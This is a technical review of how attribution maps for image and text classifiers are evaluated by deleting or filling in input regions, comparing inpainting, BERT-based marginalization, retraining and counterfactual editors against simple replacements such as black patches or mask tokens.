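The experiment is also easier for the inpainter than a deletion test. The mask covered the whole bird, so the inpainter's input contained only branches and sky, with nothing to suggest a bird. The early steps of a deletion test remove only parts of an object and leave the rest in view.

When Agarwal and Nguyen reversed the task, keeping the bird in 50 photos and having DeepFill-v1 fill in the background, the model put feathers and beaks in the scenery. It had learned to fill holes in a scene but not to generate one around an object. They suspect this is why FIDO-CA, which searches for pixels to keep, did worse than their own method. Least-relevant-first deletion should have the same problem, because it removes the background first when the attribution map highlights the object.

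Agarwal and Nguyen also ran a deletion test on the maps, filling the removed regions with zeros. The inpainting versions still scored better. Inpainting lowered LIME's AUC from 0.136 to 0.117 and the sliding square's from 0.200 to 0.177, where lower is better and a random map scored 0.208. A map normally benefits when the test uses its own filler, so the inpainting maps were at a disadvantage. This is good evidence for using inpainting in attribution methods, but it provides little evidence for using it in the test, and it relies on the kind of zero-filled images that Agarwal and Nguyen distrust.

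### How a diffusion model fills a hole

The GANs in these experiments fill a hole in a single pass, whereas diffusion models take many. Training a diffusion model involves adding noise to photographs in small steps until only noise remains, while a network learns to estimate the noise so that it can undo each step.

Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, use such a network for inpainting without retraining it. Their method works like this:

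1. Start with an image of pure noise.
2. Run the network on the whole image, which gives a slightly cleaner version.
3. Take the original photo and add enough fresh noise to match the noise level of that version.
4. Combine the two, with the kept pixels from the noisy photo and the hole from the network's output.
5. Go back to step 2 with the combined image, and continue until no noise remains.

In the notation of *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which tests the algorithm on gaps in physics data, steps 2 to 4 are

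$$x^{\text{known}}_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{\text{known}}_{t-1} + (1-M)\odot x^{\text{new}}_{t-1}$$

Here $y$ is the original photo, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $x^{\text{new}}_{t-1}$ is the network's output. The mask $M$ is 1 for kept pixels and 0 in the hole. The number $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ sets how much of the photo shows through the noise. It reaches 1 at the end, so the kept pixels come out unchanged. The network never receives the removed pixels, because step 4 discards them every time.

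A single pass of this process gives poor fills. In one of Lugmayr and colleagues' examples, the network fills a hole in a photo of a dog with fur that matches the coat but doesn't form any sensible part of a dog. The noisy copy of the kept pixels is made without using what the network has generated so far, so the two parts never fully match. To fix this, the method sometimes adds noise to the combined image, which returns it to an earlier stage, and then removes the noise again. Repeating this helps the fill match its surroundings, though the benefit levels off after about ten repeats.

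The fills are still only approximate draws from $p(\text{removed} \mid \text{kept})$, because both the diffusion network and the RePaint procedure introduce error. Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, show that RePaint is biased even in a process with just two states. They propose a corrected version and prove that it works in a linear setting, which is much simpler than that of real photographs.

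RePaint suits deletion tests because it needs no training on particular mask shapes, and every attribution map leaves differently shaped holes. But it takes a lot of computation. Lugmayr and colleagues use 250 noise levels, and at 24 points the method goes back up ten levels and comes down again, nine times. Filling one image therefore takes 250 + 24 × 9 × 10 = 2,410 runs of the network. A deletion curve with ten steps takes 24,100 runs for one map of one photo, or 241,000 if the tester averages over ten draws, as Zintgraf and colleagues did. With grey, the same curve takes only ten runs of the classifier. DeepFill-v1 is much closer to grey in speed, since Agarwal and Nguyen timed it at 0.2 seconds per image, or two seconds for the curve.

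### Repainting the evidence as the runner-up class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, also use diffusion, but they specify what the generator paints. They do this because deleting, blurring or averaging random pixels can change a prediction even when most of the content is still visible, and the new label often has nothing to do with the image. They therefore count a change of prediction as a success only if the classifier switches to the class it originally ranked second.

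For each photo and map, the test reduces the map to patches of 16 × 16 pixels and masks the top 10% of them. A version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting then fills the masked area, using the name of the runner-up class as its prompt. If the runner-up becomes the classifier's top choice, the map gets a score between 0 and 1, and otherwise it gets zero. The test repeats this for larger masks, up to 50% of the image, and takes the area under the curve of average scores, where higher is better.

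The score for a successful switch is a weight, which is meant to confirm that the repainting caused it:

$$w = \frac{\big|\,A' \cap (A \cup M)\,\big|}{|A'|}$$

$M$ is the repainted region. $A$ and $A'$ are the areas most relevant to the runner-up class in the original and repainted images, according to the attribution method under test. At the 10% step, $A'$ contains about 20 patches. If 12 of them lie in $M$, another 3 were already in $A$, and 5 lie elsewhere, the weight is 15/20 = 0.75.

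Cohen and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG and an AlexNet cat-dog classifier) and five on a vision transformer. They also included random maps. To measure how well each test separates real maps from random ones, they rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and took the distance between the average score for real maps and the score for random ones.

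| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Channel mean | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Prompted inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Inpainting's advantage over blur is small on ResNet-50 and substantial on the other two networks. On the vision transformer, inpainting scored 0.57, about the same as blur and mean filling. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers are more robust to out-of-distribution images.

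The top-ranked method also depended on the filler. On all the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first with the conventional fillers, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first with prompted inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's maps are scattered across the image, so deleting their top pixels leaves a speckled picture that confuses the classifier whether or not those pixels mattered.

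For ResNet-50 and the transformer, they then sampled ten images per conventional filler on which the two tests gave different maps the better score, and asked people which map fitted the image and its label better. The 22 participants gave 656 responses, which overwhelmingly favoured the map that scored better on the inpainting test. Agreement between participants was high, with a mean Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement).

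### What a switch to the runner-up class proves

Requiring the prediction to change to one particular class is an improvement. It excludes changes to classes such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain" that happen because the image looks odd, whereas a conventional test counts any changed prediction in the map's favor.

But the prompt makes the fill depend on the runner-up class as well as the kept pixels, so the fill no longer comes from $p(\text{removed} \mid \text{kept})$, as the conditional-distribution argument requires. The test therefore removes evidence for one class and adds evidence for another in the same step. Suppose a classifier recognises a goose by the water around it, the runner-up class is "duck", and an attribution map wrongly highlights the bird. Stable Diffusion paints a duck in the highlighted region, and the classifier switches to "duck". The map scores well because painting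 a duck there changed the prediction, even though the classifier had been using the water to recognise the goose.

Random maps are supposed to control for this, since the generator gets the same prompt for them. They are a weak control because their patches are scattered, and Cohen and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion works poorly on distant single pixels. Working in patches eases the problem, but a real map that forms one compact blob still gives the generator far more room for a convincing duck than the same number of patches scattered across the photo. Part of the separation in the table may therefore measure compactness. This also applies to SmoothGrad, because scattered maps may score too well with conventional fillers, as Cohen and colleagues suspect, but such maps may equally score too badly with a generator that works better on larger areas. A fairer control would move the real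 map's blob to a random place in the photo and repaint there.

SmoothGrad did better in another test designed to avoid distribution shift. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) made tiny adversarial changes to pixels instead of deleting them, and SmoothGrad ranked first among the 16 kinds of map they compared. Since SmoothGrad's results differ between two tests with the same aim, the ranking must depend on more than whether a test avoids strange images.

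The weight also depends on the attribution method under test. Both $A$ and $A'$ come from that method, so it partly determines its own score. If a useless method highlights the centre of every image, whatever the class, then $A$, $A'$ and $M$ are all the same region and the weight is always 1. A method that tracks the model closely could get a lower weight, for instance if the classifier recognises the repainted duck partly by the water next to it. When Cohen and colleagues removed the weight, the scores of the attribution methods moved closer together. They see this as a reason to keep it, but some of the separation it produces comes from how consistent each method is with itself. Separation isn't good in itself either, because nobody knows how far apart the methods' scores should be.

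The user study doesn't settle the matter, because it measures plausibility. Participants saw the image, the label and two maps, but not what the classifier was using. Cohen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and plausibility go together, but this assumes that their test measures faithfulness, which is the point in dispute. People may prefer compact maps that sit on the object, and there are reasons to think that the test also gives such maps better scores.

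Stable Diffusion can't generate every ImageNet class, particularly the fine-grained ones, so Cohen and colleagues had it produce 20 images per class and kept a class only if the classifier recognised at least half of them. This left 661 of the 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for the transformer. A photo enters the test only if its runner-up class was kept. The filter is sensible, but it excludes about a third of the classes as runners-up and means that different classifiers are tested on different photos.

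The test stops at 50% for a similar reason. With larger masks, the generator often produced the runner-up class by adding another object. This probably happens with smaller masks too. At the 20% step, a compact map already leaves a hole about 100 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which is enough room for another object. The limit also means that the test doesn't measure how a map orders the less relevant half of the image.

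Computing time is less of an obstacle here than with RePaint. Cohen and colleagues count ten rounds of inpainting per evaluation, compared with at least 300 for an attribution method that uses inpainting throughout. They still list speed as a limitation for large datasets.

### Removing whole parts without a prompt

*Inpainting the Gaps* (Badisa and Channappayya, 2024) leaves out the prompt and removes named parts of an object, such as a head or a wheel. It uses photos from PartImageNet, a dataset in which people have outlined these parts. Each part's score is the sum or average of the map's scores for its pixels, and a GAN called MI-GAN paints over the parts in order of score. Because each photo has so few parts, Badisa and Channappayya could generate up to 32 combinations of missing parts in advance and reuse them for every map, which avoids most of the computation that infilling requires.

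They report that, by a measure of distance between datasets, the inpainted photos were closer to the original dataset than the masked ones were. They also point out that masking leaves the outline of the removed part visible, while inpainting blends that area into the background. A standard vision transformer gave better scores on inpainted photos than on masked ones, but two other classifiers, trained on patches or small crops, showed little difference.

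One of Badisa and Channappayya's measures comes close to directly testing whether a map is right. It removes one part at a time and compares the map's ranking of the parts with their ranking by the actual drop in the model's output. The best method reached a rank correlation of about 0.42 on the standard transformer and about 0.73 on DINO, one of the patch-trained or crop-trained models. In the ordinary most-relevant-first test, the methods were nearly tied, with areas between 22.3 and 24.0 on the standard transformer. Badisa and Channappayya did not include a random map, so it's hard to tell whether the methods are all good, all bad, or too similar to distinguish using a handful of large parts.

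Badisa and Channappayya compared six inpainting models by eye and chose MI-GAN. They wanted background in the removed regions, so they rejected LaMa and ZITS, which painted the missing parts back in. That preference is reasonable for a deletion test, but it conflicts with the argument for filling regions from the conditional distribution. If a photo shows a bird's body and a hole where the head was, $p(\text{removed} \mid \text{kept})$ puts most of its weight on a head. The conditional-distribution argument therefore favors LaMa and ZITS, and MI-GAN was useful because its fills were wrong by that standard.

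## Filling removed words with a language model, and the dispute over whether it helps

Most text models accept inputs of varying length, so a tester can delete a word without replacing it, whereas an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. The deletion may leave an ungrammatical sentence, or a grammatical one with a different meaning, as when "not" is removed from "not funny".

The alternative is to have a language model replace the removed word. An inpainting model only produces sample images, whereas a masked language model such as BERT gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When a single word is missing, the tester can therefore compute the tested model's average output over plausible replacements almost exactly.

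### Averaging over BERT's suggestions

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, object to the common practice of replacing a word with zeros. For their classifiers, this means inserting the padding token that normally fills out short inputs. Neural networks tend to give lower probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, so an unimportant word can look important only because the padding token makes the input unfamiliar. In their examples, zero replacement gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to".

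Their own attribution method, input marginalization, scores one token at a time. It hides the token $x_i$ behind BERT's mask token and gets a probability for every candidate $\tilde x_i$ in the vocabulary $V$. It then puts each candidate in the gap, runs the classifier and takes the weighted average:

$$p(y\mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde x_i\in V} p(y\mid \tilde x_i, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde x_i\mid x_{-i})$$

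Here $y$ is the predicted class and $x_{-i}$ is the text without the token. The token's score is the resulting drop in log-odds:

$$a_i = \log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)} \;-\; \log_2\frac{p(y\mid x_{-i})}{1-p(y\mid x_{-i})}$$

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "a moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. When "moving" is hidden, BERT predicts "great" (probability 0.4), "short" (0.4) and "dull" (0.2), and the classifier's outputs with these words are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05. Their weighted average is 0.63. The score of "moving" is the resulting drop in log-odds (base 2), 4.25 − 0.77 = 3.48. When "film" is hidden, BERT predicts "movie" and "story", the classifier's output hardly changes, and the score is about 0.1.

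Harbecke and Alt proposed a closely related method the same year in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020).

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so the full sum needs that many runs of the classifier for each word. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which leaves 791 on average. The resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum. The method also works for several words at once, but it then requires summing over combinations of candidates. Two words with 791 candidates each make about 626,000 pairs, so computing the exact average throughout a deletion test is infeasible.

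The scores also depend on which language model fills in the removed words. Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on movie reviews and recomputed the map for the same classifier. The score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They see this as an improvement, since neither word indicates whether a review is favourable. They may be right, but because the classifier did not change, about half of the original score for "movie" came from the choice of language model.

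### Does BERT filling disturb a classifier less?

Kim and colleagues assume that BERT's replacements keep the text in-distribution. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares this kind of filling with four simpler ways of removing words.

Hase and colleagues worry about strange inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a BERT classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary and then explains its predictions by substituting the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for a lone mask token, which no training example taught it. That output depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. The same is true of a test score computed on such inputs. The standard complaint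 about strange inputs is instead that nobody can tell whether lost information or strangeness lowered the output. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model these causes don't need separating, because the tester replaced the features and the output changed.

For the comparison they trained BERT and RoBERTa (a later model of the same type) ten times each on two datasets. SST-2 consists of movie reviews labelled positive or negative. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell. A smaller fall counted as a sign that the inputs were less strange to the model. The five ways of removing a token were:

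- blocking the model's attention to it, with the text unchanged;
- replacing it with the mask token;
- dropping it and closing the gap;
- setting its embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, to zero;
- marginalizing over ten fills drawn from BERT or RoBERTa.

Attention blocking and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-placed option by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa on SNLI. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Marginalization was regularly more than ten points behind the best option, and it took about 48 hours to run where the others took at most 12. Hase and colleagues recommend attention blocking or the mask token for ordinary classifiers. (If the classifier has also trained on texts with removed words, the choice hardly matters.)

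Marginalization's poor performance is surprising. With the exact conditional distribution and a well-calibrated classifier, averaging the classifier's outputs over the possible fills gives the probability of each class given the remaining words, and no other filler could be more accurate. So BERT's ten fills must have been a poor approximation, or the comparison was biased against them.

Both are probably true. BERT learned to fill occasional gaps in mostly complete text, and Kim and colleagues stop their own test at 20% replaced for that reason. Filling in a text with 80% missing is a very different task. The comparison was also uneven. An appendix explains that for the four faster options, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction, but for marginalization they used a single set to save time. Ten random sets that each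 keep 20% of the tokens will show the classifier about 89% of the text at least once. Some of the ten-point gap must come from that, though the results don't show how much. The ranking of the four faster options isn't affected.

The good result for the mask token also contradicts Kim and colleagues, who left it out of their experiments because it "obviously" never appears when a classifier trains on its task. But the token appeared constantly in the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa, which was apparently enough for it to work well. A classifier without that pretraining might respond very differently.

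### A test that fills the gaps the same way

To show that their maps were better than those made with zeros, Kim and colleagues designed a deletion test that replaces the top-ranked tokens with tokens sampled from BERT. They worried that an ordinary deletion test would bring back the strange inputs they were trying to avoid. Their test replaces tokens until 20% of the text has changed, and the score is the area under the curve, where lower is better. On 700 movie reviews, input marginalization scored 0.497, replacement with the token for unknown words 0.517, and zero replacement 0.528. LIME, which learns a simple linear model from many partly deleted copies of the text, scored 0.662.

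In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) suspected that this test favoured input marginalization because both use BERT. They reproduced the result, then added a map that Kim and colleagues had left out, which scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the log-odds. They ran two versions of the test. One deleted the top-ranked words, and the other replaced each with BERT's most likely suggestion, whereas Kim and colleagues describe sampling from BERT. The second dataset, e-SNLI, is SNLI with human explanations added.

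| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Word dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, dropping words | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, BERT filling | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, dropping words | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, BERT filling | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |

Input marginalization has the best score in both tests that fill removed words with BERT and the worst in both tests that drop them. On SST-2, the map made by dropping words ranks first when the test also drops words and last when BERT fills them in. Pham and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with RoBERTa supplying the replacement words, and each of these two maps again scored best in the test that removed words the same way the map did.

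This kind of reversal is almost inevitable. The map made by dropping words ranks first the word that lowers the output most when dropped. The word-dropping test starts by dropping that word and measuring the output, so no other map can do better at the first step. Input marginalization has the same advantage, at least on average over many samples, when the test replaces the word with one sampled from BERT. The guarantee weakens at later steps because they remove words in combination, but the whole test has only four steps on a 20-token review.

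Pham and colleagues call this a bias of deletion tests and say that it extends to insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Blücher and colleagues found a similar but milder effect in images. The table doesn't show whether dropping words or replacing them with BERT's fills is the right way to remove them, so it can't show which map is better. A fair comparison of the two maps needs a test that doesn't depend on either filler.

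### Retraining, human highlights and random classifiers

Pham and colleagues tried several tests of attribution maps. One, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), avoids testing a model on texts unlike its training data. It removes the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words, as ranked by an attribution map, from every training and evaluation example, then trains new classifiers on the shortened texts. If the removed words were important, the new classifiers should do badly. Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers for each setting on SST-2, where accuracy on complete texts was 92.62%.

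| Words removed | Map from dropping words | Input marginalization | Random map | p-value, first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 | 0.037 |
| 20% | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 | 0.174 |
| 30% | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 | 0.197 |

They also ran a version in which BERT filled the gaps before retraining. In that version, the two maps never differed by more than 0.6 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

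Only one of the six comparisons favours dropping words at the usual 5% level. If the two maps were equally good and the six comparisons independent, one such result would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. So the retraining results support the cautious claim in *Double Trouble* that there is no evidence that input marginalization is better, but they don't show that it is worse. Both maps are better than a random one by 12 to 19 points.

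With retraining, the test also measures whether the removed words help new classifiers learn the task, which isn't necessarily the same as whether the original classifier relied on them.

Pham and colleagues next compared the attribution maps with words that people had marked as important. They divided the words in each map into highlighted and unhighlighted, using the best threshold for each method, and measured the overlap with the human highlights.

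| Dataset | Measure | Input marginalization | Map from dropping words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Overlap (IoU) | 0.238 | 0.276 |
| SST | Precision | 0.513 | 0.476 |
| SST | Recall | 0.525 | 0.608 |
| e-SNLI, marked by three annotators | Overlap (IoU) | 0.281 | 0.341 |
| MultiRC | Overlap (IoU) | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| MultiRC | Recall | 0.063 | 0.288 |

MultiRC is a reading-comprehension dataset with texts of about 300 tokens. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, and recall is the share of human-marked words that the map highlights. Dropping words does better than input marginalization almost everywhere, mostly because its recall is higher. The exception is precision on the movie reviews, where input marginalization does slightly better.

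Kim and colleagues had reported the opposite from a similar comparison. Using SST-2's sentiment labels for single words, they found that the ten highest-scoring tokens in their maps covered 72% of the positive words in positive reviews, compared with 64% for zero replacement. Both studies measure plausibility, and their results are compatible because Kim and colleagues compared their method with zero replacement, while the other study used dropping words as the comparison.

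Pham and colleagues also ran a check that comes closer to testing faithfulness. They replaced the last layer of the SST-2 classifier with random weights and made the maps again. A map that describes the classifier should change a great deal. On average, 71% of the scores changed sign in maps made by dropping words, compared with 62% in maps made by input marginalization. The second figure is lower partly because BERT can guess many words from their context, and such words score near zero whatever the classifier does. The difference is modest, but it suggests that part of the input marginalization map comes from BERT rather than from the classifier.

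To save time, Pham and colleagues summed over BERT's ten most likely candidates rather than the hundreds that Kim and colleagues used, which is a weakness in all of these experiments. They report nearly the same deletion scores for the two versions (0.4732 and 0.4783 on SST-2), but the maps have an average correlation of only 0.72, so the full method might have done a little better or worse on the other checks.

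### One missing word or many

Why would natural replacements not help? Pham and colleagues looked at how much each kind of removal hurts a classifier's accuracy.

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token dropped | −3.52 | −4.92 | −1.10 |
| One token replaced by BERT | −2.20 | −4.86 | −0.24 |
| Many tokens dropped, as in LIME | −16.38 | −25.74 | −17.85 |

A sentence with one word missing is apparently close enough to normal text that BERT has little to repair. LIME deletes about half the tokens in each of its 1,000 copies of a text, and accuracy on those copies falls by 16 to 26 points.

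The argument is sensible, but accuracy is a crude test of it. Accuracy changes only when the predicted label changes, while the attribution scores are differences in log-odds, which can shift a lot without changing the label. The large drops for LIME also mix two effects, because deleting half the words in a review removes evidence and also makes the text ungrammatical.

Pham and colleagues therefore tested BERT on a harder task. They made a version of LIME in which BERT replaces each removed word with its most likely token, and compared it with ordinary LIME in a retraining test. As before, lower accuracy after retraining means a better attribution map.

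| Retraining test | Map | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words dropped | LIME | 75.51 | 75.30 | 77.45 |
| Words dropped | LIME with BERT | 73.99 | 72.22 | 70.82 |
| BERT filling | LIME | 78.14 | 73.44 | 70.57 |
| BERT filling | LIME with BERT | 74.13 | 70.44 | 70.48 |

LIME with BERT has the lower accuracy in all six comparisons, and it also did better when a BERT trained further on movie reviews did the filling in the test. At 30%, the two maps are almost tied with BERT filling. The gap is large when words are dropped, but ordinary LIME's accuracy rises from 75.30 to 77.45 as more words disappear, and new classifiers shouldn't find the task easier with less text. The rise may occur because the deletions themselves carry information. If they remove the praise from positive reviews and leave the complaints, a new classifier can learn that leftover complaints mean a positive review.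 Higher accuracy after retraining is then not a reliable sign that the map missed the important words.

BERT filling did not improve LIME's agreement with human highlights. The overlap was 0.319 for ordinary LIME, 0.317 for LIME with BERT, and 0.313 with the further-trained BERT. An explanation can be faithful to the model without being plausible to people, so this doesn't cancel the retraining result, but it leaves that result as the only support for BERT filling in LIME.

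The experiment with many missing words is more relevant to deletion tests, because these tests remove words cumulatively. A test that stops at 20% of a short review removes about four words and probably leaves the text readable. Hase and colleagues remove up to 50% of the tokens to compute comprehensiveness, which is about the share LIME removes, and up to 95% to compute sufficiency. If natural fills help at all, they should help when this many words are missing, but BERT also has the least context to work with then.

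### Models that read from left to right

BERT has a mask token and predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Autoregressive models, including those behind chatbots, learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. A mask token in the middle of a sentence is an unfamiliar string to them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) designed a test for these models in which a second language model, the editor, rewrites the words that the attribution method marks as important.

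They built three editors by further training GPT-J and two sizes of Pythia, all autoregressive models. To make a training example, they hid between 5% and 50% of the tokens in a labelled text, then appended the label, a special marker and the original text, in that order. This trains the editor to write a complete text that fits both the visible words and the label.

The test then works like this:

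1. The model under test classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour the predicted class over the runner-up.
2. The tester hides the top 10% of the tokens.
3. The editor receives the rest, along with the name of the runner-up class, and writes a complete text.
4. If the model now predicts another class, the test stops. Otherwise the tester hides another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

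The score is the average percentage hidden when the test stops, and lower is better.

This is the text counterpart of Cohen and colleagues' test, in which Stable Diffusion repaints part of a photo as the runner-up class. The same objection applies here, that the editor can flip the prediction by adding evidence for the runner-up class, even if the classifier wasn't using the hidden words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model under test.

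Their check for strange texts uses the model's own probabilities. An autoregressive model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and the negative logarithm of that number is large for texts the model finds unlikely. They computed it for 200 original texts and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of ordinary texts count as out-of-distribution. Then they counted how many altered texts lay beyond it. They did this for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. One had further training on the dataset in question, and the other was the standard version trained to follow instructions. These are the percentages for SST-2 when the gradient norm, a simple method that scores each token by the size of the model's gradient there, chose the tokens:

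| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B editor | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-J editor | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Token dropped | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Attention blocked | 0.1 | 80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6 | 97.5 |

Attention blocking and the mask token are among the worst choices for the instruction-tuned model, although Hase and colleagues recommend these two for BERT and RoBERTa. Their advice evidently doesn't apply to models trained differently.

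The figure for dropped tokens also varies with the map. It is 19.9% when the gradient norm picks the tokens and 81.4% when KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a linear model, picks them. If dropping words makes one map's texts strange four times as often as another's, a difference between their deletion scores may have little to do with which map is right.

A text full of unknown-word tokens is improbable almost by definition, and the count doesn't show how far the classification itself went wrong. The near-zero figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model resilient to altered inputs, but they also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning erased the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise odd text. The fine-tuned Gemma may be poor at detecting such text, in which case its low percentages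 don't show that the altered texts were normal for it.

They then ranked the attribution methods on each text and compared the rankings across all seven replacements. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings agreed well across all seven. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed well with one another, while those from the simple replacements correlated poorly. This is the paper's best evidence for using an editor. However, the three editors had the same kind of training and receive the same runner-up label, so they may make the same mistakes.

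The rankings also differ between the two models. These are the average percentages of hidden tokens with the smaller Pythia editor (IMDB is a set of longer movie reviews):

| Attribution method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 |
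| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

The gradient norm leads clearly on the fine-tuned model. On the instruction-tuned model, erasure (which zeroes one token at a time) is slightly ahead on SST-2 and gradient × input on IMDB, but all methods score within about four points of random. On AG-News, a set of news articles, no method consistently beat random for that model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that attribution methods work less well on general-purpose models. It could also mean that the test is less able to distinguish between the methods on these models. With the gradient norm on SST-2, the editor changed the instruction-tuned model's prediction in only 34.5% of the reviews, and every failure counts as 50%, regardless of which words the map selected.

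### Tests on current language models

Most recent evaluations of language-model attributions use plain replacements. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measures the change in the probability of the correct next token, on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. *DMDIntel* (2026) overwrites the top tokens with whitespace. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, replaces question tokens with the padding token and image regions with a blurred copy. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models and notes that many implementations insert a baseline token because dropping tokens can shift the distribution. Inserting a baseline token keeps the text's length stable, but it may make the text stranger than dropping tokens would if other instruction-tuned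 models resemble Gemma.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, one of two recent attempts to do better, softens the perturbation but doesn't fill the gaps with natural words. It converts each map's scores into degrees of retention, instead of removing some tokens completely and keeping the others whole. It then adjusts these degrees so that every map keeps the same expected amount of the text, which prevents a map from scoring well just because its scores remove more.

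*ICE* (2026) compares dropping tokens with a kind of infilling that replaces them with retrieved tokens from the same distribution as the originals, which reduces the artefacts of deletion. The paper concludes that measured faithfulness depends on the replacement, and finds this in six languages besides English and with two attribution methods. It also cautions that the retrieved tokens may keep some of the signal the model needs, making a faithful map look less faithful than it is. This should make scores lower than dropping tokens does, but for GPT-2 on Hindi text the score was higher with retrieved tokens. *ICE* interprets this as a sign that the problem varies with the language and the model. If so, a tester would have to measure it for each model and language rather than apply a fixed correction.

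## How much simple replacements distort a model's predictions

Removing patches that shouldn't matter can help show whether a prediction changed because evidence was lost or because of the filler. If covering random parts of the background with black squares ruins a prediction, the squares themselves are probably responsible.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran this check on 10,000 ImageNet photos, each divided into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size. They painted the removed patches black for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer, keeping the remaining patches in their original positions.

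With half the patches removed at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. In one example, the ResNet labelled a photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer labelled it as a flatworm or a sea slug.

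The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first, which tend to be background. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were only weakly related to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. So a large part of the early fall in a deletion curve like this can't come from lost evidence.

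Filling pixels with the dataset mean, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel distorted predictions about as much as filling them with black. Blur distorted them less, at least partly because it leaves recognisable content behind.

The main comparison changes both the architecture and the filler. An appendix separates their effects by also testing the transformer with patches painted black. The transformer was still much less biased than the ResNet, although both were trained with the same basic data augmentation. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the difference therefore comes from the model.

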